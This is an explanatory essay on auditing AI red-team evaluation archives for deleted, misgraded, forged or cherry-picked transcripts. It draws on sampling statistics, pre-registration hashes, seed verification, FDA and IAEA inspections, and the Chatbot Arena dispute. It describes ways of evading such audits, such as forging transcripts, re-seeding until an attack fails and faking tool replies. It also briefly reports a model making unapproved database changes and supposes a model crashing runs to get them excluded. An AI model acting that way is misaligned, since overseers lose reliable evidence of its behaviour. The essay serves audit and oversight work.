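The log of a job scheduler, the program that assigns work to a company's computers, is a convenient list to compare with the archive because the company already keeps it. The log may show 50,000 attempts as a single job, so it is better for finding missing runs than missing transcripts. Although the log belongs to the developer, it can still be fairly independent if the engineers who manage the archive can't edit it, so the inspector should check who has permission to do so.

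Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have proposed counting the hours that accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, spend working. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an operator declares every workload, and the total must add up to the data centre's capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes repeating some declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that they took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on the servers' power supply, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras, but concedes that chip-hours are a fairly coarse measure.

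Chip-hour records are probably too coarse to reveal missing individual transcripts. If a run contains a million attempts that each take about the same time, 1,000 deleted attempts account for 0.1% of the run's chip-hours and a far smaller share of the data centre's. An unreported run would leave a larger gap between recorded and declared chip-hours, unless the developer declared the run as other work.

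An outsider can also measure the electricity directly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a sensor outside the chip. A monitor trained on permitted work detected all 188 episodes in which an operator hid prohibited training among permitted tasks, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the permitted work included inference (running a finished model). An evaluation is mostly inference, so an undeclared one would probably look like permitted work. The method can also fail without any sign if the operator secretly runs training while the monitor is learning what permitted work looks like.

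Billing records are more detailed. An outside company that hosts the model may charge for every request, and deleting a transcript doesn't change the bill. One attempt can involve hundreds of requests, so the inspector needs an identifier that links each request to an attempt. Large developers usually test their own models on machines they control, so there may be no bill.

If a developer numbers evaluation attempts in sequence, a gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing. But deleting the last 1,000 of 1,000,000 attempts leaves no gap, so the inspector must learn the final number from someone other than the developer. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a counter that numbered an AI agent's actions as they passed through a gateway, and used the surviving numbers to estimate how many actions had taken place. This worked well when the counter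 numbered every action and records went missing independently of one another. When a twentieth of the actions bypassed the gateway, the 95% interval for the total contained the true value in only 0.2% of simulations.

### Estimating what every list missed

If no list of attempts is complete, an auditor can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many attempts are missing from both. Suppose the scheduler lists 900 attempts, the billing records list 800, and 720 appear on both. The scheduler's list then includes 720 of the 800 billed attempts, or 90%. If it also includes 90% of all attempts, there were 900/0.9 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 980 different attempts, so about 20 are missing from both. Biologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals.

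Theodoro tested a version with three records of each action on a system that actually lost data, because the test repeatedly shut down and restarted the log-forwarding programs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had integrity problems, and counting them as failures would lower the result to 269 of 300, too low to demonstrate the study's standard of 90% success. Without the third record, which captured the system's final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

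Capture-recapture assumes that an attempt missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the next. In simulations where records of some kinds of action were a fifth more likely to disappear, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, and the output showed no sign of a problem. The method can help with accidental losses but not with deliberate ones, because someone who deletes the same bad attempts from every list breaks the assumption completely.

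### Registering the plan before the results exist

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore send a file's hash to an outsider without revealing the contents, and later prove that the file hasn't changed.

A matching hash shows that a file is unaltered, but not that it includes every record. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own protocol, which lets outsiders check a random sample of a private dataset. The owner first sends hashes of the items to several independent servers. A public source of random numbers, which produces a new value every few seconds, then determines which items the owner must reveal. Any item the owner doesn't reveal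 counts as a failure. The owner can't influence the draw, but can still leave bad items out of the list at the start.

If the developer registers its hashes after the run, it can first delete the transcripts it dislikes. It can close part of this gap by registering a plan before the run, when nobody knows which attempts will go badly. The plan should contain the model version, the task list, the grading instructions and an identifier for every planned attempt. After the run, the developer has to produce a transcript for each identifier or explain why it is missing.

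A developer could still register several plans and show the inspector only the one that turned out best. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that in their own scheme, a 10% sample of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, has a 35% chance of containing no bad item. If the owner secretly registers the data five times and keeps the best draw, that chance rises to 88%. Their solution is to agree on a name for the audit in advance and have each server accept only one registration under it. The auditor then asks the servers directly what they received, and the audit fails if any registration was abandoned. A similar rule for evaluations would stop a developer from quietly dropping a registered run.

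A developer could still rehearse a test without registering the run. *MemStrata* (2026), which reports test results for a memory system, warns that hashes and signatures don't prevent someone from "selecting favorable outcomes outside the harness", the software that runs the test. To find an unregistered rehearsal, the inspector needs a record that the hardware or its operator made at the time.

### Unreported tests in a drug laboratory

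Drug inspectors also look for unreported trial runs. Manufacturers must test their products before release, and they have a reason to repeat a test that goes badly. Laboratory instruments usually keep their own logs, called *audit trails*, so inspectors can compare what the instrument did with what the laboratory reported.

FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of Ava Inc., a manufacturer in Willowbrook, Illinois. The company's analysts had been making "trial injections", running a product sample through a testing machine before the official test. In one case, a trial result for a skin treatment fell outside the permitted range. The analyst made a second trial injection, then repeated the test from another position in the machine and obtained a passing result. The laboratory reported only the pass and did not investigate the failures. Its notebook had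 no record of how the analyst had prepared the earlier samples.

Investigators found stored output from such tests. On another machine, the activity log for October 2023 to October 2025 listed samples run from the position analysts used for trials. In the public letter, the agency blacked out the number of entries.

Ava replied that the trial injections verified the condition of the equipment. The FDA rejected this explanation because the company had to keep and review all data from product samples, and because it had generally reported trial results when they passed and disregarded them when they were worse. The company's own written procedure for one kind of machine required a trial injection but excluded it from the raw data. The FDA asked for an independent review of every trial injection from the previous five years.

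Ava's records also showed drug tests on an infrared instrument between 23 and 30 September 2025, when the instrument's audit trail showed no activity. An analyst told investigators that the system often crashed. Either the audit trail had lost data or the tests had not taken place as recorded, and the letter doesn't establish which.

Shimoga Chemicals, an Indian manufacturer, is another example besides Ava. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure*, reports that the FDA criticised the company over unreported sample injections in July.

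The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is a run that the developer calls a warm-up, a smoke test or a debugging run. Engineers need such runs to check their software, but the inspector should see the results of any that used the real tasks and the real model. The developer should also keep its scheduler log where the evaluation team can't change it. Ava's analysts shared one login for some equipment and had permission to delete data. Investigators found deleted test files in the computer's recycle bin, but they might have missed them if an analyst had emptied it.

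### How many entries to check

An inspector with an independent list can draw entries from it and look for each one in the archive. Let N be the number of entries on the list, d the number missing from the archive, and β the accepted chance that the sample contains none of the missing ones. In a random sample of n entries, each missing entry escapes selection with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β gives

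n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 1,000,000, d = 1,000 and β = 5%, the result is about 3,000. The earlier zero-finding formula gives almost the same number, since 1,000 in 1,000,000 is a rate of 0.1%. This version is handier when the inspector is worried about a number of missing records and not a rate:

| Missing attempts out of 1,000,000 | Draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
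| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the formula to check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons, as *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains. Inspectors sort a facility's inventory into groups of similar items. For each group, they work out d, the number of items a country would have to divert to obtain one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose a store has 200 similar containers, diverting a significant quantity would mean emptying ten of them, and the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing the diversion. They then check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) containers, rounded up to 42.

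The formula slightly overestimates the sample size because it assumes that selecting one missing item does not affect the chance of selecting another. The exact sample size for the 200 containers is 41. Inspectors adopted the approximation in the early 1990s because they could work it out on a hand-held calculator. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr of the IAEA, found that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

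A country could also take a little material from many containers, so the IAEA checks some items with more precise instruments. An AI developer could similarly keep every transcript but cut off the last few messages, where the model did something wrong. An auditor could find the transcript by its identifier but would have to open it to notice the cut.

### Letting a computer match the lists

Nuclear inspectors sample because they have to measure physical containers. If both lists of AI attempts are digital and use the same identifiers, a computer can compare a million entries in seconds. It will find one missing transcript as reliably as 1,000, so there is no reason to draw 3,000 entries by hand.

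The inspector should check the scheduler's list of identifiers against the archive, and the archive against the list. An identifier that appears only on the list points to a missing transcript, while one that appears only in the archive may belong to a forged transcript or a different run.

Matching depends on exact identifiers. Theodoro also tried matching records by what the agent had done, but this sometimes paired two different actions that had the same effect. The identifiers should therefore come from the software that launches the attempts, and the developer shouldn't be able to reassign them later. Otherwise the developer could copy 1,000 harmless transcripts and give them the missing identifiers. A search for duplicates would catch exact copies, but rewritten ones would need the same checks as any other forgery.

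### The effect on a rare event

Suppose the comparison shows that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 attempts (0.1%) have no transcript, and the archive contains 2,000 successful attacks. The published success rate is 2,000 in 999,000, or 0.2%. If the inspector counts all the missing attempts as successes, as ballot auditors would, the rate rises by about half, to 3,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.3%.

The same gap hardly matters for a common event. If half of the archived attacks had succeeded, counting the missing attacks as successes would raise the success rate from 50% to 50.05%.

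The missing attempts could also have succeeded at the same rate as the rest. In that case they would contain about two successes, and the published rate would be correct. To narrow the range of 0.2% to 0.3%, the inspector has to find out why the transcripts are missing.

### Checking the reasons for exclusions

Many attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a lost network connection. Developers usually record a reason, or *exclusion code*, and leave these attempts out of the results. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, removed infrastructure failures before one analysis, and these were roughly 27% of the original attempts. With that many exclusions, an inspector who assumes the worst about each one learns very little. If 2% of the remaining attempts were successful attacks, the true rate across all attempts could be anywhere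 from about 1.5% to 28%.

A few exclusions can also change a score considerably. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents speed up scientific software. The provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks. The paper counted these as failures, which gave a score of 59.4%. Excluding them gives 65.6%. Either figure is defensible if the researchers explain it, but they need to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

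Their rules are a good example for a developer to follow. If the infrastructure or the connection to the model fails before producing a valid result, a new run chosen in advance replaces the failed one. If the agent runs out of memory or time, the result stands, because the agent caused the failure. Otherwise a model could crash the computer during a bad attempt and have the attempt removed.

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, a study of damage to simulated company databases, Khurdi (2026) used another sensible rule, counting an attempt once it reached the model. If the model made a damaging change and an error followed, the attempt still counted as damage. If an error occurred without any change, Khurdi included the attempt only in a cautious upper estimate. Khurdi excluded one batch of 16 attempts because the model's host returned an error every time and no request reached the model.

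The study also shows why repeating an attempt is risky. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 attempts, so a single attempt would look clean about 84% of the time. If an engineer could blame a bad attempt on the infrastructure and try once more, the reported result would look clean about 98% of the time. The launch list should therefore give every retry its own identifier.

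*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports how many of its planned runs were scored, which was 2,062 of 2,073 in its additional experiments. One of its analyses counts every unscored run as unsuccessful. This is cautious in a test of ability, where success is the favourable result, but not in a test of attacks.

Sampling becomes useful again when the inspector checks the reasons given for missing attempts. Suppose the developer marks all 1,000 missing attempts as "infrastructure error". The inspector samples 59 and looks for evidence of each error in a log that the evaluation team can't edit. A network failure, for example, should have disrupted other jobs at the same time. If the log supports all 59 reasons, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 50 of the 1,000 are false. Even if 50 of the missing attempts were successful attacks, the success rate would rise only from 0.2% to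 about 0.205%.

If even one reason turns out to be false, the inspector should check all 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, which is reasonable when there is evidence that somebody hid a result.

### Unreported versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over unreported AI results concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result.

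The leaderboard did not list the private versions, so the researchers built an independent frame by collecting about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. The sample included 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 when the site's separate image leaderboard is counted. These are minimum figures because the researchers could count only versions that appeared in their sample.

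They also submitted two copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's operators that the two were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was ordinary statistical noise, because their intervals overlapped. This is true, since each score had a margin of about 20 points in either direction. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores will benefit from the noise even if neither score is wrong.

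The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that helping companies find their best model was good, and that any bias would fade as new users voted.

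Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena answered the charge of favouritism by pointing out that any company could test private versions and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Arena has adopted only part of this. In its reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, goes further and says that Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score. It also keeps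 a public list of retired models.

Companies can still test several private versions of a model, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing is complete. Neither Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nor the policy it replaced requires companies to publish how many versions they tested.

New votes are a good remedy for a leaderboard that collects them continuously, but they don't help with a safety evaluation that a developer runs before release and never repeats.

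### Reporting the best of several runs

The benefit of choosing the best result is easy to calculate if the runs are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution. The expected best score of k runs is the true average plus a multiple of the standard deviation of a single run's score:

| Number of runs | Expected gain of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
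| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

The gain grows more slowly as runs are added, so a company gets most of it from the first ten. The table also explains much of the disagreement over Chatbot Arena. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, whereas a gain of 100 points from ten versions implies about 65. Chance alone could plausibly produce a standard deviation of 5 points, but much of a 65-point one would have to come from real differences between versions. That part of the gain is genuine if the company releases the version that scored best.

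In a safety evaluation, the best score is often the lowest one. Suppose the true success rate of attacks is 5% and each run makes 1,000 independent attempts. A typical run has 50 successes, with a standard deviation of about 7. The lowest of ten runs has about 39 on average, and the lowest of 27 has about 36. A developer who ran the evaluation 27 times could report only the lowest run and publish a rate of about 3.6%, supported by 1,000 genuine and correctly scored transcripts.

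This matters most when the developer has promised to stay below a threshold. If the threshold were 4%, a single run would fall below it about 6% of the time. The chance that at least one run falls below it would be nearly half with ten runs and about 80% with 27.

Chance affects the rate less in larger runs. With 100,000 attempts per run, reporting the best of ten runs would lower the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. However, runs with different prompts or safeguards can differ by much more than chance would produce, and that difference can't be calculated from the size of the run.

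An inspector should check every run on such a short list instead of sampling. If one of 27 runs is missing from the results, the inspector must check 26 to have a 95% chance of finding it, and checking the last one takes little extra effort. The inspector should ask for a list of every run of the evaluation on that model, including abandoned runs and debugging runs that used the real tasks, and compare it with the scheduler's log.

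With the full list, the developer can report the average of all comparable runs. For 27 runs of 1,000 attempts each, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points, which makes it more accurate than any single run. Reporting the average also gives developers no advantage for running more tests. A developer that publishes only one run should at least state how many it ran, so that readers can allow for the choice.

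## A worked inspection of one million transcripts

Suppose a developer attacks its own model 1,000,000 times before release, making 100 attempts with each of 10,000 attack prompts. It reports 2,000 successful attacks, a rate of 0.2%. A regulator would object to a true rate of 0.4%, so the inspector has to find out whether the developer has hidden about 2,000 more successes.

The inspector has the developer freeze the archive, then lists every run and compares that list with an independent one. The inspector then draws a random sample of runs, re-grades them and makes a decision based on the results.

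### Fixing the claim and the archive

The inspector first needs the exact claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) looked at nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one yes-or-no harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. The inspector also needs to know what was counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

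In the hypothetical case, the 2,000 reported successes could come from 2,000 different prompts that each worked once, a fifth of the total, or from 20 prompts that worked every time. Either way, the published 0.2% is correct only as a rate per attempt.

The developer then gives the inspector a hash of every transcript, score and grading instruction. The inspector writes down the tolerable rate, the sample size and the rules for disputed cases before opening any transcript.

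The inspector compares the developer's list of runs with an independent frame, here a cloud provider's launch log, which the developer can't edit. If the log and the archive use the same identifiers, a computer can match all 1,000,000 attempts, so this step needs no sampling.

### Drawing the sample

Calandrino, Halderman and Felten's *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* describes a careful way to draw a sample in an election when some of the people involved may be dishonest. Officials first number all the items, so that nobody can argue later about which item a number refers to. They create the seed only once nobody can change the results.

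Each participant rolls five ten-sided dice ten times in private, writes down the 50 digits and seals them in an envelope. Officials open the envelopes in public, and a computer combines all the digits into one seed. If a single participant rolled honestly and kept the digits secret, nobody could have predicted the sample, even if everyone else cheated. Anyone can check the computer's result by running the same program on the same digits.

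Rolling dice in public to pick each item directly is simpler, but Calandrino and colleagues point out that a skilled cheat can switch or weight a die in plain view. Someone who could stop one die from landing below five could falsify every item whose number contains only digits below five, because none of those items would be picked.

Orange County, California, has officials and members of the public roll dice to choose only the seed. The county then publishes the seed and the name of the program on a page called *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*.

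The inspector, the developer and the regulator could each supply an envelope of digits for sampling the evaluation archive. The developer cannot predict the sample without knowing the inspector's digits, and the inspector cannot steer it towards embarrassing records without knowing the developer's.

### Re-grading the recorded failures

A hidden success that is still in the archive must be among the 998,000 attempts recorded as failures, so the inspector draws the sample from those. If 2,000 of them were really successes, the discrepancy rate would be 0.2004%. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the inspector needs

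ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.002004) = 1,494

or about 1,500 readings. Readers who recognise only 80% of the successes in front of them need about 1,870. The 80% is the figure that Mohl and colleagues assumed for human graders, and nobody has measured it for records like these.

At ten minutes each, 1,870 readings take about 312 hours. If the 2,000 hidden successes exist, the inspector will probably find one sooner, with an even chance of doing so within about 430 readings, or 72 hours. If there are no hidden successes, the inspector has to read the full sample.

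The inspector can mix 100 of the recorded successes into the transcripts to be read, without telling the readers which they are. This keeps the readers alert and gives an estimate of their sensitivity, accurate to within about eight percentage points. The estimate will probably be too high, because the developer's grader already recognised these successes and the ones it missed may be harder to spot.

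The archive passes if the readers find no successes and fails if they find one. With one success, the best estimate is about 670 hidden successes, but the 95% upper limit is about 3,200, which would put the true attack rate above 0.5%.

This rule can penalize a developer for a few honest mistakes. An archive with 200 misgraded attempts has a true rate of 0.22%, well below 0.4%, but it would fail about a quarter of the time. An inspector who expects some mistakes can plan from the start to read 2,960 transcripts and allow one discrepancy. This plan keeps the risk of passing an archive with 2,000 hidden successes at 5%, and the archive with 200 mistakes passes 92% of the time.

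### Adding a scanner

Suppose the inspector also runs a scanner over all 998,000 recorded failures, and it flags 20,000. If it catches 90% of the hidden successes, 1,800 of the flagged transcripts, or 9%, are discrepancies. A random sample of 50 flagged transcripts would include at least one discrepancy 99% of the time, and readers with 80% sensitivity would recognise at least one 98% of the time. Reading the 50 takes about eight hours.

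If the scanner catches only 10% of the hidden successes, the chance that those 50 include one falls to about 40%, and if it catches none, the chance is zero. The inspector can't tell beforehand what share of them the scanner catches, so passing the archive with two-phase sampling still takes the 1,500 random readings, or 1,870 with imperfect readers.

### Hiding successes in two ways

A developer might misgrade 1,000 successful attacks and delete another 1,000, hoping that each group is small enough for its check to miss. Suppose a computer can't match the provider's log to the archive, so a person has to look up each entry by hand. The inspector draws 1,500 recorded failures to re-grade and, separately, 1,500 log entries to look for in the archive.

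With perfect readers, each check now has only a 78% chance of finding something. But the developer has to escape both, and the chance of that is 0.22 × 0.22, or 5%, so the combined detection probability is still 95%. Any other split gives practically the same result, because each hidden success adds the same amount to the developer's risk, however it was hidden.

This works only if each check has the full 1,500 draws. If an inspector split 1,500 draws equally between the two checks, the overall chance of detection would be 78%.

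Unexplained gaps also increase the sample size. Suppose the log shows 400 attempts with no transcript, and the inspector counts them all as successes. Only about 1,600 misgraded attempts would then bring the true rate to 0.4%, so readers with 80% sensitivity would need about 2,330 readings instead of 1,870. The extra reading would take about 77 hours. Investigating the 400 gaps would take about 67 hours and might explain them, so it is the better use of time.

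### Attempts that share a prompt

The 100 attempts at one prompt tend to have similar results, since some attacks work better than others. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. Whether clusters matter depends on how the inspector draws the sample.

A simple random sample of all the recorded failures needs no correction for clustering. Every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the detection probability depends only on how many hidden successes there are, not on which prompts they belong to. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to correct for clustering depends on the study's design. They simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters and sampled 1% of the units at random. In one such sample, the usual correction increased the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100, even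 though the uncorrected figure was right.

An inspector may prefer to draw 285 prompts and read ten attempts at each, because a reader then has to understand each attack only once. This does need a correction, called the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

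where m is the number of attempts drawn per prompt and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same prompt. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the inspector needs 2,850 readings instead of 1,500.

Correlations in real data can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, measured a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt, with 20 outputs per prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so its 2,400 outputs gave estimates only as precise as 407 independent outputs would.

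Kaur cautions that the design effect is an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from prompt to prompt. With the same correlation of 0.1, about 2,140 readings are enough here under that model, so the factor of 1.9 is conservative.

Neither calculation accounts for a developer who chooses where to hide the successes. If all 2,000 come from 20 prompts that worked every time, a sample of 285 prompts has only about a 44% chance of including any of the 20. A simple random sample of 1,500 transcripts would still have a 95% chance of finding a hidden success. When falsification is the concern, the convenience of reading ten attempts together isn't worth the greater risk of missing the hidden successes.

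Predicting the model's future behaviour requires a correction for clustering even if somebody has read the whole archive, because future attackers will write new prompts. Abadie and colleagues regard the correction as justified when the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction as a sliding scale. A hundred attempts at a prompt count as one observation if they always have the same result, and as a hundred if their results are unrelated.

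With a correlation of 0.1 and 100 attempts per prompt, the design effect is 10.9. Treating the million attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.19% to 0.21% for the success rate on new prompts. Correcting for the design effect widens the interval to 0.17% to 0.23%.

Even the wider interval applies only to new prompts that resemble the old ones. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Real attackers' prompts may be closer to the test sets, but there is no large public collection of them to check this. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, a test result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use.

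### Invented transcripts and repeated attempts

A developer could also replace 2,000 successful attacks with invented failures. The identifiers would match the log and re-grading would reveal no errors, so the inspector needs a way to test whether the model produced the text.

Running the attempt again is an unreliable test because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in how computers round numbers can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 repetitions of the same request to one model produced 80 different answers.

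Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by checking the recorded text instead of generating new text. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, so an inspector who has the model and the seed can recreate the noise and check whether each recorded token has the highest total. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Checking the text is also faster than generating it, because the model can process the whole transcript at once.

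This method detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens on two models with eight billion parameters. An invented answer would presumably be at least as easy to detect. But the researchers tested answers of at most 512 tokens from fairly small models, and they were looking for faulty settings, not forged transcripts.

If the developer kept no seeds, the inspector can measure how likely the recorded text is under the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this test needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some faults and is easy to evade. When they adjusted the randomness of a degraded model until its average likelihood matched the real model's, the test told the two apart little better than guessing.

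The developer can also save a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. This doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a forger can run their own text through the model and save a valid fingerprint.

A developer could get around the seed check too, by repeating a successful attack with new seeds until it failed, then filing the failure. Because that failure would be a genuine output, the plan registered before the run should fix the seed for every attempt. A forger could also falsify the replies from outside tools, such as by changing "access granted" to "access denied", and let the model respond to them. The model's words would pass the check, so the inspector would need the tools' own logs to detect the change.

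New attempts can still test the success rate. If the model and its safeguards are unchanged, about 8,500 new attempts are enough to tell a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. We would expect about 17 successes if the archive is accurate and about 34 if the developer hid half of them. This test works however the developer hid the successes, but someone has to grade the new attempts independently.

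An inspector can also check the archive by repeating a single prompt. Suppose the archive shows no successes in 100 attempts at that prompt. A success on the inspector's first new attempt could be luck, but three successes in ten new attempts would make the archive hard to believe. If all 110 attempts had the same chance of success, the probability that all three successes would fall among the inspector's ten is about one in 1,800.

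### Following up a suspicion

An experienced inspector will want to look into anything odd, such as a group of attacks in one language with suspiciously few successes. The random sample doesn't allow for this, because its calculations are valid only if every transcript has a known chance of selection.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what an auditor can conclude when earlier cases guide the choice of later ones. Such a sample can test whether every sizeable group of cases meets some standard, but it can't estimate an average, because the auditor deliberately looks for problems. The auditor may choose any group at any time, but must draw cases at random within it.

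The method uses a betting account like those in election audits. Suppose the standard is that at least 98% of the recorded failures are correct in every group that makes up 1% or more of the archive. The inspector starts with $1, multiplies it by 0.918 for each correct record and by 5 for each wrong one, and rejects the standard if the account reaches $20. If every group meets the standard, the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how the inspector moves between groups or when the inspector stops. Three wrong records among 20 bring the account to about $29.

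That would show at least one group has an error rate above 2%. It wouldn't refute the published rate of 0.2%, because a group of 10,000 attempts with a 2% error rate contains only 200 hidden successes. The inspector should report the finding separately and use only the random sample to test the overall rate.

Passing an adaptive audit is weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that a particular auditor will eventually find a failing group. Rejecting it shows only that this auditor would not find one. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the auditor has used up a preset budget of cases. In simulations with science questions, they made a model worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could expose it in 15 to 25 cases, while auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty model.

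They also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without being told which they were. A developer who wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to hire a weak auditor, and a reader can't judge a passing result without knowing how the auditor searched.

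### What a pass means

Suppose the inspector finishes the 1,870 readings and finds nothing. The 5% risk is the chance of finding nothing if the developer hid 2,000 successes, not the chance that the developer hid them.

If the inspector initially put the chance of such falsification at 10%, and an honest archive always passes, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.0055

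or about 0.6%. *vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system, uses the same formula for the chance that fraudulent ballots remain after a clean check.

The result assumes that the checks can detect any falsification that occurred. If half of the likely methods are invisible to them, such as careful forgery or a run on unlogged machines, a clean result says nothing about that half:

| Chance of falsification before the inspection | After a pass, if the checks cover every method | After a pass, if they cover half |
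|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 34% |

An inspector who started at 10% and can't rule out forgery has therefore learned much less than the 0.6% suggests. Reading more transcripts would barely change the last column, but fixing the seeds in advance or obtaining the tools' logs would help far more.

The initial 10% is a judgement, and the developer and the regulator will probably disagree about it. The inspector can avoid the argument by publishing the detection probability and letting readers choose their own starting figure.

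Kaur shows how the confidence needed depends on the initial probability of falsification and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks accepting a false claim is 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one. It should then accept the claim only if the odds of falsification are at most 1 to 100. If the initial probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the inspector needs a test that a falsified archive passes at most 9% of the time, so the 5% test is enough. If the initial odds are even, the limit is 1%, which requires about 2,870 readings.

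### Wording the opinion

Financial auditors have standard wording for their conclusions. In the model report in PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor gives the opinion that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. The auditor also explains that the audit sought "reasonable assurance" and examined evidence "on a test basis". The model report contains no sample size or confidence level. An inspector of evaluation records can be more precise, and could sign this:

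> After the developer fixed the archive, we matched every attempt in the cloud provider's log to a transcript. We re-graded a random 1,870 of the 998,000 recorded failures and found no successful attack. If 2,000 or more of the 998,000 had really been successes, and our readers recognise 80% of the successes they read, we would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The opinion should add that it doesn't cover attempts missing from the provider's log, invented transcripts, or the model's behaviour outside this evaluation. Brundage and colleagues designed their assurance levels to make explicit what readers must assume in order to trust an audit.

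The following sentence would overclaim:

> We are 95% confident that attacks on this model succeed only 0.2% of the time.

The inspector tested whether the true rate was as high as 0.4% and did not confirm a rate of 0.2%. The sentence also turns a detection probability into a degree of belief about the result and extends a finding about one set of records to all attacks on the model, including those not yet tried.

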